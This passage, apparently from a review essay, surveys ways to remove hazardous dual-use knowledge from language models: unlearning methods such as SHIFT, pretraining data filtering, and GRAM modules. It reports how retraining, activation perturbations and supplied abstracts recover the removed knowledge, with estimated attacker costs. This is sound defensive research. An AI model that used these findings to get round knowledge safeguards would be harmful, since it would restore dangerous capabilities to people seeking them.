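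An animal preference is much simpler than a body of virology knowledge, and these teachers expressed it openly. When Tang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, the transfer shrank greatly but didn't disappear. Most of the preference had therefore passed through the probabilities of animal names. Unlearning suppresses the probabilities of the right answers, which should stop hazardous facts from transferring in the same way, provided those probabilities are suppressed on all the text used for distillation.

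### Learning from a damaged copy without keeping it

A method from November 2026 uses the damaged copy only to work out what the student should learn. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, call it SHIFT. It applies to facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, and each round has four steps:

1. Make a copy of the model and move its weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning.
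2. Train the copy briefly on the retain set.
3. On the forget answers, work out how far the copy's log-probabilities differ from the current model's, and add this difference to the current model's to get a target. From the second round on, double the difference first.
4. Discard the copy. Train the current model to match the target on forget text and its original predictions on retain text.

The first step removes half of everything that fine-tuning added, and the second restores what can be learned from the retain set. The copy should then lack half of what was learned only from the forget set, so later rounds double the change. The first round doesn't, because the copy differs most from the model then, which makes doubling the change least reliable. If "Paris" has a log-probability of −0.36 in the current model and −0.86 in the copy, the doubled change gives a target of −1.36, before rescaling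 so that the probabilities sum to 1. The same step also raises answers that are more likely in the copy than in the current model, so the target includes a replacement for the forgotten answer.

Luong and Chen tested SHIFT on TOFU's invented authors with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On four measures of forgetting, SHIFT's models were on average 3.7 times as close to a model trained without the forgotten authors as those of NPO, the next best of eleven methods. Training the smallest model took 19 minutes with SHIFT and 15 with NPO. Luong and Chen also retrained the unlearned models on half of the forgotten authors and tested them on the other half. SHIFT's models stayed closer than any other method's to a comparison model retrained the same way.

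Keeping the copy as the final model worked less well. After four rounds, it scored 0.57 for general usefulness, compared with 0.71 for SHIFT. Luong and Chen group UNDO with methods that keep a damaged copy, but they trained their copy only briefly on the retain set, whereas UNDO repairs its student until it nearly matches the teacher.

SHIFT's resistance to retraining is surprising, because it trains the original weights to imitate a filtered model, and the Korean and arithmetic models relearned quickly after the same treatment. The most likely reason is that TOFU tests a small set of facts about fictional authors that the model learned in fine-tuning, while the Korean model had learned an entire language in pretraining. Deeb and Roger also found facts learned in fine-tuning easier to erase. SHIFT can't be applied to pretrained knowledge as it stands, because it needs a copy of the weights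 from before the model learned the material.

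## Models that were never taught the material, as a yardstick

Lee and colleagues could compare unlearning with perfect filtering only in models of up to 300 million parameters. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing the text on hazardous biology that their filters could find. Retraining one of these filtered models shows how much an unlearned model should recover if unlearning removed the knowledge.

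### Filtering the text before training

The filter works in two stages. O'Brien and colleagues first had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. About 92% of pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data without further checks. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then checks the rest and keeps harmless ones, such as advice on covering a cough.

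One model used a strong filter throughout training, which skips the classifier and drops every document containing two or more of the filter's terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A second model used the same filter for most of its training but used the classifier in the final phase, which contains more scientific text. The classifier cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

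Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some text twice to replace what was removed. They did no worse on general tests. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% of the compute for training. Pretraining takes much more compute, but a developer has to do it anyway, and only has to do it once if the filter is ready beforehand.

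The models are weak for their size because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on WMDP biology. Retraining therefore has less knowledge to recover than with Zephyr, which started at 64%. The filter is also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of those it flags belong to the target. General benchmarks may not show what a model loses when the other 56% are removed.

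### Why the answer options had to go

A model can score well above chance on WMDP biology just by picking the longest option, so O'Brien and colleagues added 1,076 cloze (fill-in) questions. As in Shone and Dunlap's second scoring method, the model is never shown the options together, and its answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. This format excludes questions that need the full list, such as those with "All of the above" as an option.

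The comparison has to correct for length, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The first answer has the higher total probability, at 0.010 compared with 0.008. But the geometric mean per token is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second counts as the model's choice.

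O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget set with false biology, hoping that false beliefs would make the true facts harder to learn. Training filtered models on these texts often raised their WMDP scores instead. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions. If so, even a filtered model's score gains after retraining may overstate what it has learned.

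### Filtered and unlearned models under the same retraining

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training, to the unfiltered model. They left out TAR, which they considered too compute-heavy and delicate. Before any retraining, circuit breakers did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on fill-in questions, where the filtered models scored at the level of guessing.

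O'Brien and colleagues then retrained all the models on the WMDP biology forget set, the source of the filter's key terms, for two passes totaling 305 million tokens. The filtered models were the most resistant on both kinds of question, and their resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps. The researchers say this is more than ten times as much retraining as methods applied after pretraining had withstood.

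Retraining on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology gives the clearest result, because any biology knowledge the model recovers can't be newly learned. This retraining did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training.

The forget-set curves average four runs at the same learning rate, two that trained all the weights and two that trained low-rank adapters. As with TAR, these averages could hide a run that succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues accept that other attacks would probably recover more. But the same is true of their circuit-breaker models, which had already done worse.

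In one of the comparisons, the attacker left the weights alone and added an optimised disturbance to the activations. Filtering resisted this attack less well than circuit breakers with latent adversarial training on multiple-choice questions, but better on fill-in questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance triggers general tricks for picking an option.

### What a filtered model can still do

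A model never trained on a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a layperson without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, models trained on filtered data did well. Models that also had circuit breakers still failed, because circuit breakers disrupt the processing of such text even when it is in the prompt.

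The two methods therefore protect against different attacks. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model also made it more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to disturbed activations, and may have slightly improved its resistance to retraining. But every combination failed when an attacker retrained the model and also supplied the abstract. This failure matters less if the attacker already has the right document, since O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could then read it without the model's help.

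Filtering also seems to work poorly against tendencies such as toxicity. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, whereas a precise fact comes from a few documents and can be removed with them. RepSelect also worked poorly against such tendencies, though it is applied to a model that has already been trained.

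### Putting the knowledge in neurons that can be deleted

Filtering virology out of the pretraining data withholds that knowledge from every user of the model, including vaccine researchers. To offer versions with different knowledge, a developer would have to pretrain each one separately. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general technique that avoids this by controlling which parts of the model learn from which text. It can direct learning to chosen neurons, weights or activations.

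Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The work comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of neurons, a module, to every MLP layer for each category of dual-use knowledge. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

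where E_core is the ordinary MLP, Eᵢ is the module for category i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

On a batch of virology text, the model predicts with the core and the virology module together. The optimiser always updates the virology module, updates the shared weights with a set probability (0.5 in the main experiment), and never updates the cybersecurity module. On a batch of general text, it always updates the shared weights. Sometimes (with probability 0.2 in the main experiment) a randomly chosen module is also switched on and updated, so that the core learns to work with modules present.

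The shared weights learn some virology, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies by describing them as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. This matters to anyone who retrains the model. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied the probability of updating the shared weights from 0 to 1. As the probability rose, the model got better at general text but also recovered more of the deleted topics after retraining.

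The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each category had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion of general text. Since a developer can keep or delete each of the four modules, a single training run gives 16 configurations. The modules worked together even though the model had never trained with all of them active at once.

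### How GRAM stands up to retraining

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a text as well as a normal model did 60% of the way through its training. The figures below come from a 26-million-parameter model on the children's stories and cover topics it should not know. "Maximum entropy" is the unlearning method Lee and colleagues used for some of their teachers.

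| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the topics | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, modules deleted | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The first row starts high because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English. Its rise of 0.09 comes entirely from new learning, and GRAM rises by the same amount. The model unlearned with maximum entropy ends almost where it would have been without unlearning.

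The 800-million-parameter model gave a similar result. Roland and colleagues retrained it on about half a million tokens from each forgotten category, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best checkpoint. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while maximum-entropy unlearning was mostly reversed.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger models recovered a smaller share of what they lacked. Much of that trend may come from the design of the test. The retrainer always had half a million tokens, but the original training text grew with the model. Half a million tokens is about a fifth of the virology text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The share recovered also compares each model with a normal one of its own size. In absolute terms, as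 Roland and colleagues note, the larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects.

GRAM's most interesting advantage appears when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data and, when filtering, treated the unlabelled half as general text. The filtered model reached a ratio of 0.85 on the forgotten subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, which trained on unlabelled text with every module on. Once a module has specialised in virology, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from further virology text, labelled or not. However, they removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document.

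Pretraining on general text only, then training a low-rank adapter for each category, is simpler and did about as well with full labels. But these adapters interfered with one another when several were on, and like filtering they failed when half the labels were missing. Nobody has tested how well GRAM's separation survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

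### How much text it takes to catch up

Filtering and GRAM have an advantage that no unlearning loss can have, because the developer chooses them before pretraining. A developer who has already trained a model, or who finds a new hazard afterwards, would have to pretrain again to use them, but could apply an unlearning loss to the finished model. It would therefore be unfair to fault an unlearning loss just for falling short of filtering. The gap can still be measured by comparing how much retraining each model needs to match a normal one.

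Shilov and colleagues did this with models of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Their own method, selective gradient masking, is a relative of GRAM that reserves some of the existing neurons and attention heads for biology and sets them to zero after training. The table gives the amount of biology text each model needed to predict biology as well as an unfiltered one:

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
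|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million |
| Also without medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

All four eventually caught up. The original corpus held roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the strictly filtered model took about two thirds of that amount, and restoring the RMU model took about a tenth. By this measure, RMU gave about a seventh as much protection as never teaching the subject.

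That fraction depends heavily on the filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with replacing only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder. On medical text, their largest model did as well as a normal model trained with 1/30 of the compute when they filtered whole documents, and 1/7,000 when they filtered only words and phrases.

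Rathi and Radford then retrained these models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. This took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The second figure seems hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues claim for document filtering. Medicine appears in many ordinary documents, so a document filter probably misses more of it than of specialised virology. The studies also used different end points. Rathi and Radford waited for complete recovery, but the RMU model's loss fell steeply at the very start, so someone who needed only most of the knowledge could have stopped much earlier. RMU's resistance to retraining also weakened faster than filtering's as models grew.

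Filtering was much cheaper to undo in protein language models, which predict the amino acids in a protein much as a language model predicts words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed good at predicting others. Retraining them on the missing virus families restored the lost ability. This cost more for larger models, but only about $80 of GPU time for the largest.

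Computing was also cheap for O'Brien and colleagues. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. They expect data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only material considered safe enough for research. Someone retraining a filtered language model has to find or write a lot of text that contains the missing knowledge, whereas Wikipedia was enough for retraining the circuit-breaker models.
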